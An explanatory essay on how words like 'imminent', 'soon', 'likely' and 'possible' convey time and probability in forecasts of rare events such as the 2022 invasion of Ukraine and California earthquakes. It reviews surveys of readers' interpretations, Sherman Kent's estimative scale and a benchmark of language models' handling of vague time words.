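# "Soon", "imminent" and "likely": how to state time and probability in forecasts of rare events

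## What must a forecast say, and what do "soon" and "likely" leave out?

A forecast is a claim about whether, and usually when, an event will happen. Forecasters of wars, large earthquakes, epidemics and market crashes often use words rather than numbers. Words such as "soon", "imminent" and "short-term" don't give a date or a length of time, and words such as "likely" and "unlikely" don't give a numerical probability. Readers have to fill in the missing figures themselves, and their figures differ widely. Psychologists have measured how much readers disagree, and seismologists, weather services, intelligence agencies and doctors have drawn up scales to reduce the disagreement.

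### "Imminent" in early 2022

On 18 January 2022, as Russian troops massed at the border in the weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, said that Russia "could at any point launch an attack on Ukraine" (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Believes Russia Could Attack Ukraine 'At Any Point'*, 2022). A week later, a reporter asked whether the president's view of the risk had changed. Psaki answered that an invasion "remains imminent", then immediately said that nobody could predict what Vladimir Putin would decide. At the same briefing, she said that the word "imminent" "has a pretty intense meaning" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, January 25, 2022*, 2022).

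Presidents Biden and Zelensky argued by telephone on 27 January over how imminent the threat was, according to three people briefed on the call and cited in *Zelensky questions U.S. warnings of "imminent" invasion in Biden call* (Axios, 2022). The next day Zelensky complained to foreign journalists of panic. *Zelensky calls on other countries, media to not cause fear* (Kossov, 2022) reports that he blamed it for 12.5 billion hryvnia of investment, about $446 million, leaving the country. The currency had just closed at its lowest level against the dollar in seven years.

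On 2 February 2022, Psaki told reporters that officials had stopped calling a Russian invasion of Ukraine "imminent" because the word had sent a message they did not intend, "which was that we knew that President Putin had made a decision" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, February 2, 2022*, 2022). She still said, "He could invade at any time". The invasion began 22 days later, shortly before dawn on 24 February (Biden, *Statement from President Joe Biden Ahead of the Two-Year Anniversary*, 2024).

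"Imminent" had conveyed both how near the event was and how sure the speaker was that it would come. Psaki objected only to the implied certainty. Translation made the problem worse. In Ukrinform's *Biden's "Imminent" invasion statement caught up in translation mix-up*, the linguist Volodymyr Ilchenko pointed out that Ukrainian outlets had translated the word as "nemynuche", which means "inevitable" and conveys certainty but not nearness. East View Press' *Letter From the Editors* doubted that the translation explained Zelensky's anger, since he knows English, and added that "imminent" implies the event will come unless somebody acts. That seems right about Zelensky, but Ukrainian newspaper readers saw only the translated word.

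The phrase that survived was safer for the speaker and told the listener less. For Russia to invade by a given date, Putin had to give the order in time, and the army had to be able to carry it out:

P(invasion by the date) = P(order in time) × P(army can act in time, given the order)

American officials had good evidence about the army, because the troops were in plain sight. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said at a White House briefing on 11 February that an invasion could begin at any time "should Vladimir Putin decide to order it". Suppose the probability that the army was ready was 0.95. The chance of an invasion was then about 10 percent if the chance of an order was 0.1, and about 86 percent if it was 0.9. "Could invade at any time" is true in both cases. Sullivan described the chance of an order only as "a very distinct possibility", and said it was "hard to assign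 percentage probabilities to any of this".

In November 2026, CNN reported on American intelligence about Iranian plans for an attack in Washington with a dirty bomb (an explosive that scatters radioactive material) or a chemical weapon. Its sources said Iran was building up its options and no strike was about to happen. Croucher (2026), in *Scary intel drops are their own kind of dirty bomb*, counted three claims in the report: that Iran was considering an attack, was preparing one, and was able to carry one out. Croucher expected the public to hear a single urgent threat. This is a columnist's guess about readers, but the three claims do have different probabilities, and the disclosure gave no confidence level for any of them.

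### The parts of a forecast that can be checked

In 1976 a panel of the US National Research Council said that an earthquake prediction must specify the expected magnitude range, the area and the time interval, all precisely enough that "the ultimate success or failure of the prediction can readily be judged". The panel also wanted a confidence level with every prediction. Robert Wallace, James Davis and Karen McNally quoted the panel's definition in a 1984 paper on terminology, reprinted in Shearer (1985), *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*.

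Applied to events other than earthquakes, the definition has five parts: an event, a place, a time window with a stated start and end, a probability, and a resolution rule, which is fixed in advance and decides whether the event happened. The 1976 panel wanted a clear verdict but did not ask for a separate rule to reach it, relying instead on the precision of the other parts. That is nearly enough for earthquakes, because instruments record their magnitude and location.

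In a forecast of war, the name of the event doesn't settle what would count. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Russia had the forces for a "full-scale invasion", he replied that he was not sure what the reporter meant by it, and spoke of "a major military action" instead. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014 and had backed separatists in eastern Ukraine ever since, so some people would have counted a ten-kilometre advance in the east as the invasion, while others would have seen it as more of the same. A forecaster could have settled beforehand what would count with a rule such as "Russian ground forces take and hold a town that Kyiv governs today".

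The parts of a forecast also depend on one another. As Wallace, Davis and McNally noted, the probability of an earthquake rises when the forecaster lengthens the time window or lowers the magnitude. Readers therefore learn little from "likely" without a deadline or from "soon" without a probability. Combining such words does not help much either. Sullivan's statement on 11 February, "It may well happen soon", gives no end date or numerical probability.

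The official wordings of 2022 differ a good deal when set against these parts.

| Date | Wording | Time window | Probability | What would have shown it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | An invasion "remains imminent" | Near, with no end date | High by implication, though Psaki declined to predict | Unclear |
| 2 February | "He could invade at any time" | Open from now on | Anything above zero | No date at all |
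| 11 February | "Distinct possibility", perhaps before 20 February | Partly dated | Above zero, no number | No date at all |
| 18 February | Putin has decided; attack "in the coming week" | About seven days | Close to certain | A quiet week |

The last row is Biden's. "I am convinced he has made the decision," he said of Putin, as Good Morning America reported, and he named Kyiv as a target. Strictly, Biden was describing what Russian forces intended, so he could have defended his statement if Putin had later changed his mind. He also kept diplomacy open, announcing in the same appearance that the American and Russian foreign ministers would meet on 24 February (Biden, 2022, *Remarks by President Biden Providing an Update on Russia and Ukraine*). Even so, the warning could be checked against the calendar, and the attack came on the sixth day. Sullivan's forecast of 11 February is harder to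 score. He had said only that an invasion could come by the 20th, so he was not wrong when that date passed without one.

### Vagueness and uncertainty

Two different things are missing from a sentence like "an invasion is imminent", and more intelligence can supply only one of them.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, in which someone who knows every relevant fact still cannot say whether the word applies. Psaki called the invasion imminent on 25 January, and it began 30 days later. Both dates are known, but they don't settle whether the invasion was imminent when she said so. An attack the next morning would clearly have qualified and one in 2025 would not, but no particular day in between marks the change. Probability words are vague in the same way, since no percentage marks the point at which a possibility becomes "distinct".

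Uncertainty is ignorance about the world, and better information can reduce it. In January 2022 American officials did not know whether Putin would order an attack, and a spy in the right room might have told them. The word "imminent" has a different problem, which is vagueness. It doesn't specify a number of days, and intelligence about Putin's plans could not have supplied one.

Vagueness and uncertainty can occur without each other. Astronomers know that Halley's Comet will return in 2061, so "the comet will be back soon" is vague but involves hardly any uncertainty. "There is a 30 percent chance that Russian ground forces take a government-held town by 28 February" is highly uncertain but clear about what it claims. A forecaster can remove most vagueness at once by choosing a date and a number, even when the evidence is poor, but can reduce uncertainty only by getting better evidence.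 Sullivan's difficulty with percentages came from the evidence, and he could have expressed it with a wide range, such as "somewhere between 40 and 80 percent by the end of February". A Ukrainian finance official and an American deciding whether to leave Kyiv would have understood even that wide a range in the same way, but they understood "imminent" differently.

### Base rates and rare events

A reader who gets only a word can fall back on how often such things happen. The base rate is the frequency of events of the same kind in general, before anyone looks at the special features of the present case. Wallace, Davis and McNally gave some for California from the historical and geological record. An earthquake of magnitude 7.5 to 8 on the northern San Andreas and Hayward faults had a chance of about 1 percent a year. For one of magnitude 7.5 on the Newport-Inglewood faults, it was less than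 0.1 percent. (Statisticians call the chance per unit of time, for an event that has not happened yet, a hazard rate.)

A rare event is one that is improbable within the period a forecast covers, and it often has few or no past cases. If the chance of a large earthquake stays at 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. The same earthquake is therefore rare in a forecast for next year but much less so in a forecast for the next 30 years.

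Base rates are hardest to find where readers need them most. The forecaster has to choose what counts as "the same kind" of event, and for a war there may be only a handful of such cases. Kossov reported that Zelensky, in January 2022, considered the situation no more intense than in the previous April, when Russia had massed close to 126,000 troops near Ukraine and had not invaded. The comparison was reasonable, but it relied on a single case.

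When events are rare, listeners also see too few outcomes to learn what probability a forecaster's words stand for. Suppose two weather forecasters both say that rain is "likely", but one means 70 percent and the other 90. After a hundred such forecasts from each, it should have rained about 70 times for the first and 90 for the second, so listeners can tell them apart. If two seismologists both call an earthquake "unlikely", but one means 1 percent a year and the other 2, the difference is much harder to detect. Thirty years without an earthquake have a probability of 74 percent if the first is right and 55 percent if the second is, so they favour the first estimate by only about 1.4 to 1, even though the second is twice as high. Scientists can partly get round this by pooling many faults, because a hundred independent faults at 1 percent a year should produce about one earthquake a year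 between them. Forecasts of war in Ukraine can't be tested this way, because there aren't a hundred similar cases to pool.

A single correct forecast does not settle much either. The invasion of 24 February was three times as probable under a forecast of 90 percent as under one of 30 percent. That is some evidence for the bolder forecaster, but far too little to establish what "imminent" or "distinct possibility" should have meant.

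Forecasts of rare events offer few chances for testing, and vague wording removes even those. At the November 1984 meeting that Shearer minuted, the earthquake council heard two statements about California. William Bakun and Allan Lindh, of the US Geological Survey, expected an earthquake of about magnitude 6 at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault, in 1988, give or take four years. William Ellsworth, also of the Survey, remarked that a large earthquake "would not be unexpected in Southern California at any time". The Parkfield window closed at the end of 1992 without such an earthquake, which did not come until September 2004. The forecast was clearly wrong, and seismologists could ask why. Ellsworth's remark could not be proved wrong, because it was consistent with both a large earthquake the following week and forty years without one.

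Ellsworth was talking to colleagues, but official warnings have had the same defect. Until October 1983 the Geological Survey could issue a "hazard watch", defined as covering a possible event "within an unspecified period of time". It issued earthquake watches for the southern San Andreas in 1976 and for the Mammoth Lakes area of eastern California in 1980. A watch with no end date stays in force until somebody withdraws it. At the 1984 meeting John Filson, who ran the Survey's earthquake office, was still asking the council to update or cancel the old statements.

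## How long is "soon"?

When Jen Psaki called the invasion of Ukraine "imminent", it was 30 days away. It is hard to say whether that stretched the word, because few researchers have measured how much time people take such words to mean. Those who have done so agree that the amount varies with the event.

### The same word with different events

"John has just smoked a cigarette" suggests minutes, while "John has just married" suggests days or weeks. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder used this pair of sentences in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* (1985) to introduce two experiments on words such as "soon", "recent" and "just". Participants read sentences about everyday acts and estimated the time between each act and the moment of speaking. They gave longer estimates for infrequent acts and for acts that take longer.

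Frequency probably matters because each new occasion replaces the last one as the most recent. Someone who brushes their teeth every day has done it six more times since last week, so last week's brushing no longer counts as recent. A wedding last week still does, because another wedding is unlikely to have replaced it so quickly.

Nearly forty years later, Kenneweg, Balcerak Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Vague Deictic Temporal Adverbials*, found virtually no other experiments on such words. Their own study was larger than the 1985 one and used English rather than Dutch. It tested "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". Kenneweg and colleagues gave people a time and asked how well a word fitted it, whereas Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder had given people a word and asked for a time. In a typical item, raters read that Tom's birthday was one day ago,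 and then saw the statement "Tom had his birthday recently". They chose one of five answers, from "doesn't apply" to "completely applies", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

In each questionnaire, 100 raters judged all four words for a single event at seven elapsed times. The published paper covers five events: brushing teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a year abroad and a marriage. The group later added a sabbatical.

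"Just" and "recently" fitted best straight after the event and less well as time passed, with "just" declining faster. For a marriage four days old, the median rating was 1 for both words, but at four months "recently" fitted better. The ratings followed a similar curve for each event but changed at different speeds. They changed fastest for brushing teeth, then for the birthday, the vacation and the year abroad, and slowest for the marriage.

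On Kenneweg and colleagues' account, marriage should not have come last, because they had ranked it between brushing teeth and a year abroad in both duration and frequency. Raters may have thought of the decades a marriage lasts rather than the wedding day, or important events may stay "recent" for longer. The researchers left such influences for later work.

They had also chosen the elapsed times from their own experience. For "just" and "recently", the times ran from five minutes to a day for brushing teeth, and from four days to a year for a marriage. Raters who see only times of up to a day may judge them relative to each other, which would produce some of the stretching. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the 1985 experiments supplied their own numbers and still gave longer times for rarer and longer acts.

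### A formula for "recently"

Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, fitted two formulas to the ratings for all six events. The first depends only on the event and the second only on the word:

x = ½ [1 + erf(t / (σₑ√2))]

fit of the word = exp[−½ ((x − μₐ) / σₐ)²]

Here t is the time since the event, and σₑ is a time scale specific to the event. The error function, erf, gives the first formula the S-shaped cumulative curve of a normal distribution. x is 0.5 at the moment of the event and approaches 1 as time passes. The researchers interpret x as the probability that the event can be said to have happened before now, but it is easier to think of it as a measure of elapsed time relative to σₑ. In the second formula, μₐ is the value of x at which the word fits best, and σₐ determines how quickly the fit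 declines on either side.

The fitted values of μₐ and σₐ are 0.48 and 0.04 for "just", 0.45 and 0.09 for "recently", 0.78 and 0.19 for "some time ago", and 1.00 and 0.23 for "long time ago".

For a vacation, σₑ is 396,579 minutes (about 275 days), so one day (1,440 minutes) is comparatively short and x is 0.501 after a day. That is 0.57 standard deviations from the best value for "recently", so the fit is exp(−½ × 0.57²) = 0.85. For brushing teeth, σₑ is only 935 minutes (about 15.6 hours), and x is 0.938 after a day. That is 5.4 standard deviations from the best value for "recently", so the fit is practically zero, while "long time ago" has a fit of 0.96.

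Setting the fit to 0.5 and solving for t gives the time after which each word has lost half its force.

| Event | Time scale σₑ | "Just" falls to 0.5 after | "Recently" falls to 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 15.6 hours | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Birthday | 219 days | 15 days | 31 days |
| Vacation | 275 days | 19 days | 39 days |
| Sabbatical | 555 days | 38 days | 78 days |
| Year abroad | 862 days | 59 days | 121 days |
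| Marriage | 1,621 days | 110 days | 228 days |

"Recently" lasts about 2,500 times as long for a marriage as for brushing teeth. It also lasts about twice as long as "just". That ratio is the same for every event by assumption rather than as a finding, because the model's formulas depend on the event only through σₑ.

On average the model missed individual ratings by 0.20, slightly less than one step (0.25) on the five-point scale. Some of the error comes from disagreement between raters, since a single curve can't match conflicting ratings. Kenneweg and colleagues compared their model, which has ten curves, with one that had a separate curve for each of the 24 pairs of word and event. The 24-curve model did no better overall.

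No event can score above 0.86 for "recently", even if it ended a second ago, because x starts at 0.5 and "recently" fits best at 0.45. The vacation's score of 0.85 is therefore almost the maximum, and it doesn't mean that raters were 15 percent doubtful.

To use the model for a war or an earthquake, a forecaster would need a σₑ for that event. The researchers acknowledge that the only way to get one so far is to run another survey. They suggest that events of similar duration and frequency might share a value, but nobody has tested this.

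### Language models and vague times

The same group then asked whether language models read these words as people do. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,300 questions about invented household events, such as Tom eating risotto in the kitchen. Each model received a list of between 5 and 100 dated events and a question about them. Some questions named a date or a period such as a month, others used expressions such as "yesterday" or "last month", and the rest used the vague expressions "just", "recently", "some time ago" or "long time ago". Averaged over four models, accuracy was 0.84 with dates, 0.58 with expressions like "yesterday" and 0.39 with the vague expressions.

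That drop is less severe than it looks, because the vague questions have no right answer and the researchers scored them differently. They surveyed 50 native speakers for each type of event and used the median ratings as probabilities. Suppose Tom ate risotto two hours ago and also a week ago, and a model is asked whether he ate it "a long time ago". The median ratings were 0 for two hours and 0.75 for a week, so the model earns 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". Even a model that always gave the better answer would score below 1.

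Some of GPT-4's errors on the vague questions probably came from the length of the list rather than the vagueness of the words, because its score fell by 0.34 as the list grew from 5 events to 100. The prompt may also have contributed, since Kenneweg and colleagues chose it by its results on the other two kinds of question. The smaller version of Llama 3 scored 0.45 on the vague questions, slightly ahead of the larger version and GPT-4, although it did worse than both on the other questions.

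All four models are several generations old as of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Newer studies have mostly covered other topics. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is about distance in time rather than vague words, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) is about probability words.

### Sooner by feel, later by the calendar

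A person may call an event "soon" even when their own estimate of its date is far off. Jing Hu and Sam Maglio of the University of Toronto asked people about future events whose dates they didn't know, such as using a gift certificate. People estimated the time in days or weeks, or said how far away the event felt. Neuroscience News' *When Three Months From Now Feel Right Around the Corner* (2018) reprints the abstract of their paper.

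The researchers put some participants in an abstract frame of mind, focused on why they would do something, and others in a concrete one, focused on how. The abstract group gave later dates for the event than the concrete group, yet said it felt closer.

Hu and Maglio attribute the reversal to the span of time people have in mind. Abstract thinking widens this span, and people judge whether an event is "soon" by comparing their estimated wait with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person expects to use the certificate in 90 days and is thinking about the coming year. The wait is about a quarter of that span, so it feels short. Another person expects to use it in 30 days but is thinking only about the next two months. This wait is half of the span, so it feels long even though it is 60 days shorter.

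If forecasters do the same, a strategist who thinks in decades could say a war is coming "soon" and mean a later date than a logistics officer who says it is "a while off". But the experiments were about personal plans, and nobody seems to have repeated them with forecasters.

Other work supports the idea of a shifting span. *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date delay effect* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) describes a small study in which 98 participants each rated a single period on a ten-point scale from "very short" to "very long". One group rated "3 h and 50 min" and the other "2 and a half days". The first group gave higher ratings, even though its period was shorter. Its members presumably judged the period against other things measured in hours, so a rating of "short" can't be compared between the two groups.

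Times stated in numbers are somewhat vague too. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told consumers how long a project would take and asked for the earliest and latest dates it might finish. The dates were 140 days apart when the stated time was "1 year", but only 84 days apart when it was "52 weeks". People apparently took the smaller unit as a sign that the speaker had calculated more carefully. Still, a spread of 140 days around a stated year is modest compared with the range of "recently", which can mean two hours or seven months.

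### How "short" became "long" in AI forecasting

Frequency can't explain how people use timing words for something that has never happened, such as the arrival of advanced AI. People in the field use "timeline" to mean an estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability, and they sort timelines into "short" and "long".

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes how the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would arrive within, say, 30 years. The short view needed a lot of defending. Toner cites an 8,500-word blog post from 2016 that argued for a chance of more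 than 10 percent by 2036.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* takes up Toner's point and gives a more recent example of "long timelines". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. That was then 20 years away, a wait that had earlier counted as "short".

The change is larger than the difference in years. The old "short" view was only that there was a real chance within 10 or 20 years, whereas a median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Anyone who gives even odds within 20 years therefore also holds the old "short" view. Erdil's "long" timeline would have counted as short ten years earlier, although the targets differ somewhat, since "extremely advanced AI" and the automation of remote work need not arrive together.

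Advanced AI had not arrived at any point in this period, so a change in its frequency cannot explain why the meanings of "short" and "long" changed. Forecasters used the words to compare their timelines with one another's, so when most of them came to expect advanced AI earlier, both words came to refer to earlier dates. To interpret "long timelines" in an essay from 2016 and in one from 2025, a reader needs to know what other forecasters expected in each year.

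The time scale people have in mind also depends on who they are. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Toner's essay describes a room of computational physicists who were asked whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed and replied, "not in our lifetimes". This is one anecdote, but the physicists answered in terms of lifetimes, while people at AI companies were arguing about years.

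### "Soon" in forecasts of rare events

No published experiment appears to have measured how long readers think "soon" or "imminent" is in a forecast of a war, an earthquake or an epidemic. The 1985 experiments included "soon", but in sentences about everyday acts. The recent English surveys tested only words about the past. Kenneweg and colleagues mention "soon" in their introduction but did not test it.

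"Soon" may cover as much time before an event as "recently" covers after it when the date is known, as with a birthday, but this is doubtful for an invasion. Raters who judge whether Tom married "recently" know exactly when he married, and only the word is vague, whereas a forecaster who says that an invasion is coming "soon" doesn't know when or whether it will come. A reader who takes this "soon" to mean "about two months" may be reporting the meaning of the word, a guess about the enemy's plans, or a mixture of the two.

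Researchers have come closest to measuring words about the future by studying scheduled events. Hürriyetoğlu (2019), in *Extracting actionable information from microtexts*, collected Dutch tweets sent in the eight days before 60 football matches. Hürriyetoğlu knew the kick-off times and so could match each time expression with the number of hours left. The median was 18.5 hours for "tomorrow" and 68 hours for "Sunday". "Straks", which means "soon" or "later on", was among the most common expressions, with 5,108 uses, but Hürriyetoğlu's table of examples gives no median for it.

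The lengths did not carry over well to other events. When a system had learned time expressions from other concerts, its estimate of a concert's start time was off by an average of 13.8 hours. When it had learned them from football matches, the error was 19.6 hours. Matches and concerts are both scheduled events that people travel to and queue for, so lengths learned from matches would probably carry over far worse to coups. The method also needs dozens of similar events with known dates, which aren't available for rare events.

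A dictionary of timing words would avoid the need for past cases. *An open dataset of Chinese duration expressions* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) asked 55 people to put numbers on expressions such as "a while" and "shortly", and the published list gives a length in days for 84 of them. But the participants saw each expression without an event. If "recently" can mean two hours or seven months, each number is an average over whatever events the participants happened to imagine.

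A few outliers can also distort the mean of a set of times. In the football tweets that said there was less than an hour to go, the median time actually left was 0.88 hours, but the mean was 21.4 hours, presumably because a few people were counting down to something else. The Chinese dictionary uses means as its main figures, although Zhang and colleagues also publish the medians.

Some vague words can't be assigned even a rough range of times. *Extraction and Normalization of Vague Time Expressions in German*, by May, Zaczynska and colleagues, presents a notation for vague times in news articles, where they made up almost 30 percent of all references to time. The notation can record "in a few days" as between one and nine days after publication. The paper has no such solution for "bald", the German for "soon", because the word doesn't even imply a unit of time.

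Readers therefore have little basis for judging how long "soon" is for a rare event. If the 1985 pattern held for all events, "soon" would cover the longest time for the rarest ones. A seismologist might then reasonably say that an earthquake will come "soon" if it is due within 20 years on a fault that breaks once in several centuries, but a tenant with a two-year lease would probably take the word to mean something much shorter. The event's duration doesn't settle the question either, since an invasion can last a morning or several years. The AI case suggests that readers may borrow a scale from other forecasts, but it is a single case, not an experiment.

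The nearest evidence on "imminent" comes from medical papers that define the word but don't test how readers understand it. *Specialist palliative medicine physicians and nurses accuracy at predicting imminent death* counts death as imminent within 72 hours. *The Accuracy of Imminent Death Diagnosis in a Palliative Care Setting*, a study of a hospital in Riyadh, tested the diagnosis against death within 14 days. *Telling is Caring*, which is about dying children, uses "roughly the last few weeks of life" and notes that the term is hard to define. These definitions differ by a factor of more than four, even though specialists in dying see death constantly and know that it will come.

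Suicide is much rarer among the people who contact a helpline, and far from certain in any one case. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* reports interviews with helpline staff, who have to decide when a risk is "imminent" enough to act on. The services had no firm consensus on what the word meant, so staff described their own definitions. They typically looked for a suicide plan with a specific timeframe.

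## What do "likely" and "unlikely" mean to readers, and does that change for rare events?

Researchers know much more about how people read "likely" than "soon". Since the 1960s they have asked students, doctors, intelligence analysts and others to turn probability words into percentages. Some of the earliest work followed a forecast of war whose writers disagreed about what its wording meant.

### A "serious possibility" of invasion

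In March 1951 American intelligence agencies jointly assessed the chance that Soviet satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year, and concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had worked on the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

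Kent told the story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. After the conversation, he asked the other board members what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 to about 80 percent. This shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department had. The estimate was the board's 29th in five months, and its members might have been agreeing all along on sentences that each of them read differently.

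The 1951 estimate was better than many warnings because it named an event, a country and a year, but it lacked a probability. No attack came, but a single outcome could not show which board member had been right.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but abandoned that scheme because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five bands: "almost certain" (87 to 99 percent), "probable" (63 to 87), "chances about even" (40 to 60), "probably not" (20 to 40) and "almost certainly not" (2 to 12). These bands don't cover a forecast of 15 percent, or any forecast between zero and 2 percent, where many rare events belong.

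Kent gave "possible" no number. He wanted to reserve it for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned adjectives in front of it. He knew that ordinary speakers also use "possible" for low odds, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent, and he thought adjectives made this worse by moving the word into the upper half of the scale. One phrase he singled out was "a distinct possibility", which is almost what Jake Sullivan said about Ukraine in February 2022.

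Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the project gave language a false precision. Kent conceded one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too, and that a writer who chooses "probable" to mean 75 percent gains nothing if those readers take away only a general impression.

### What analysts and officials understood

David Wark tested the poets' argument in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, printed directly after Kent's essay. He surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a percentage, in steps of ten, or marked it "Not Applicable". The policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of respondents came within 10 points of the most common answer.

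| Expression | Kent's chart | Analysts' most common answer in Wark's survey | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 87–99% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Probably | 63–87% | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 70% | 83% | not asked |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Possibly | no number | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Serious possibility | ruled out | 60% | 49% | 70% |

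"Likely" and "unlikely" passed, but "serious possibility" failed, and the analysts' answers for it clustered around two separate values. The policy officers' most common answer for the phrase was higher than the analysts'. In 1951, policy officers had instead taken it to mean a lower probability than the analysts intended.

Wark's test for a consensus was generous. Someone who takes "unlikely" to mean 10 percent and someone who takes it to mean 30 percent both count as agreeing with the most common answer, although the second expects the event three times as often. A fifth of the analysts still fell outside that range. The 50 percent for "possibly" results partly from the scoring, because Wark recorded a marked range as its midpoint. An analyst who thought the word covered everything from 10 to 90 percent was therefore recorded as 50, the same as one who meant an even chance.

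The survey also included two timing phrases. Two-thirds of respondents took "next year or so" to mean one to two years, and the rest took it to mean one to three. For "next few years", most respondents chose a range starting at two years but disagreed about where it ended: 19 percent chose two to three years, 30 percent two to four, and 34 percent two to five.

### Steady averages and the split over "possible"

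*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions across 20 studies. The participants included students, physicians and science writers. For most expressions the averages differed only modestly between studies, even though the people, instructions and form of the question varied.

They also found a rough rule for "very" and for negations such as "un-". The modified word lies half as far from its end of the scale as the original did from its own end. If a positive word stands for x percent, this gives:

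"very" + word = (100 + x) / 2

negated word = (100 − x) / 2

"very" + negated word = (100 − x) / 4

With "likely" at 70 percent, "very likely" is 85, "unlikely" is 15 and "very unlikely" is 7.5. "Likely" is therefore closer to 50 percent than "unlikely" is, and their values add up to 85 rather than 100. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, by Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, compared positive and negative expressions directly and found the same asymmetry, except in expressions built on "chance".

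The rule also illustrates how poorly ordinary words describe rare events. If each additional "very" halved the number again, a forecaster would need four of them before "unlikely" to get below 1 percent. Such phrases are untested and too awkward to publish. In Mosteller and Youtz's figures, "impossible" and "never" averaged 1 percent. A large earthquake on the northern San Andreas and Hayward faults has about the same probability in any one year, but seismologists would not call it impossible.

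Some of this comes from the response options in the surveys. Wark's respondents could not choose any value between 0 and 10 percent, and Mosteller and Youtz noted that the response scale affects the results for extreme values. A survey in whole percentages cannot distinguish a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean one in a thousand from a reader who takes it to mean one in a million.

Teigen's (2022) review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, finds that people broadly agree at the group level on what such words mean, but that individuals differ more than most of them realise. In one study, interpretations of "not certain" ranged from 5 to 70 percent. An average is therefore more useful to a weather service that addresses millions of people than to an analyst who writes for one minister, whose interpretation may be far from the average.

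"Possible" is a major exception, even when readers' answers are averaged. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 17 to 89 percent for it, with a mean of 42. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* explains that readers split into two groups, one close to zero and the other close to 50 percent. The mean falls between the groups and describes neither. The split resembles the two uses Kent described, one for low odds and one for anything short of certainty, although the surveys did not ask people which use they had in mind.

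### Why "unlikely" differs from "a small chance"

Two expressions can stand for the same percentage and still leave readers expecting different things, because a probability word usually draws attention either to the possibility that an event will happen or to the possibility that it won't. Teigen calls this directionality. "A chance" and "possible" point towards the event happening, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "uncertain" point towards it not happening.

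Psychologists test for directionality by asking people to complete a sentence. People say that a tennis player has "a chance" of winning because she is strong and skilful, but that her victory is "uncertain" because of her opponent's skills. Another test is to add "very", which raises the probability conveyed by positive words and lowers the probability conveyed by negative ones.

"A small probability" is one of the few ambiguous cases, because the noun points towards the event while the adjective suggests reasons against it. Teigen suspects from informal observation that "the probability is small" sounds more negative because it ends on the word "small". Numbers are even more ambiguous. When people had to explain a 30 percent chance of success, they gave reasons for success about half the time.

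The choice of direction can change what people decide to do. In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants read about a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all of those who read that there was "some possibility" it would help advised her to try it, compared with only a third of those who read that its helpfulness was "quite uncertain". Among those given a numerical probability, 58 percent recommended the treatment. The researchers took both phrases to mean about 30 to 35 percent. If some participants took "quite uncertain" to mean less than that, part of the difference came from the probability rather than the direction.

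Whether a speaker chooses a positive or a negative phrase often depends on whether the estimate has risen or fallen. A forecaster who has raised a probability from 30 to 60 percent tends to call the event "probable", while one who has cut it from 90 to 60 tends to call it "not certain". The listener therefore learns something about the trend that "60 percent" alone would not show.

Kent noted in a footnote that negative words are a particular problem for rare but serious events. If there is a 30 percent chance that an enemy is preparing something important, an analyst following Kent's own chart would write "unlikely". Kent thought the word would sound far more dismissive than the analyst intended, so he suggested using a few more words in the sentence.

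Later experiments supported Kent's suspicion. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark describe a task in which people see a chart of how far past floods have reached and then complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tend to write a distance beyond any flood on the chart. People whose sentence gives a numerical probability instead of "unlikely" don't do this. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so people look for something that has never happened. A geologist who writes "unlikely" to mean 20 percent may therefore leave residents thinking the probability is zero.

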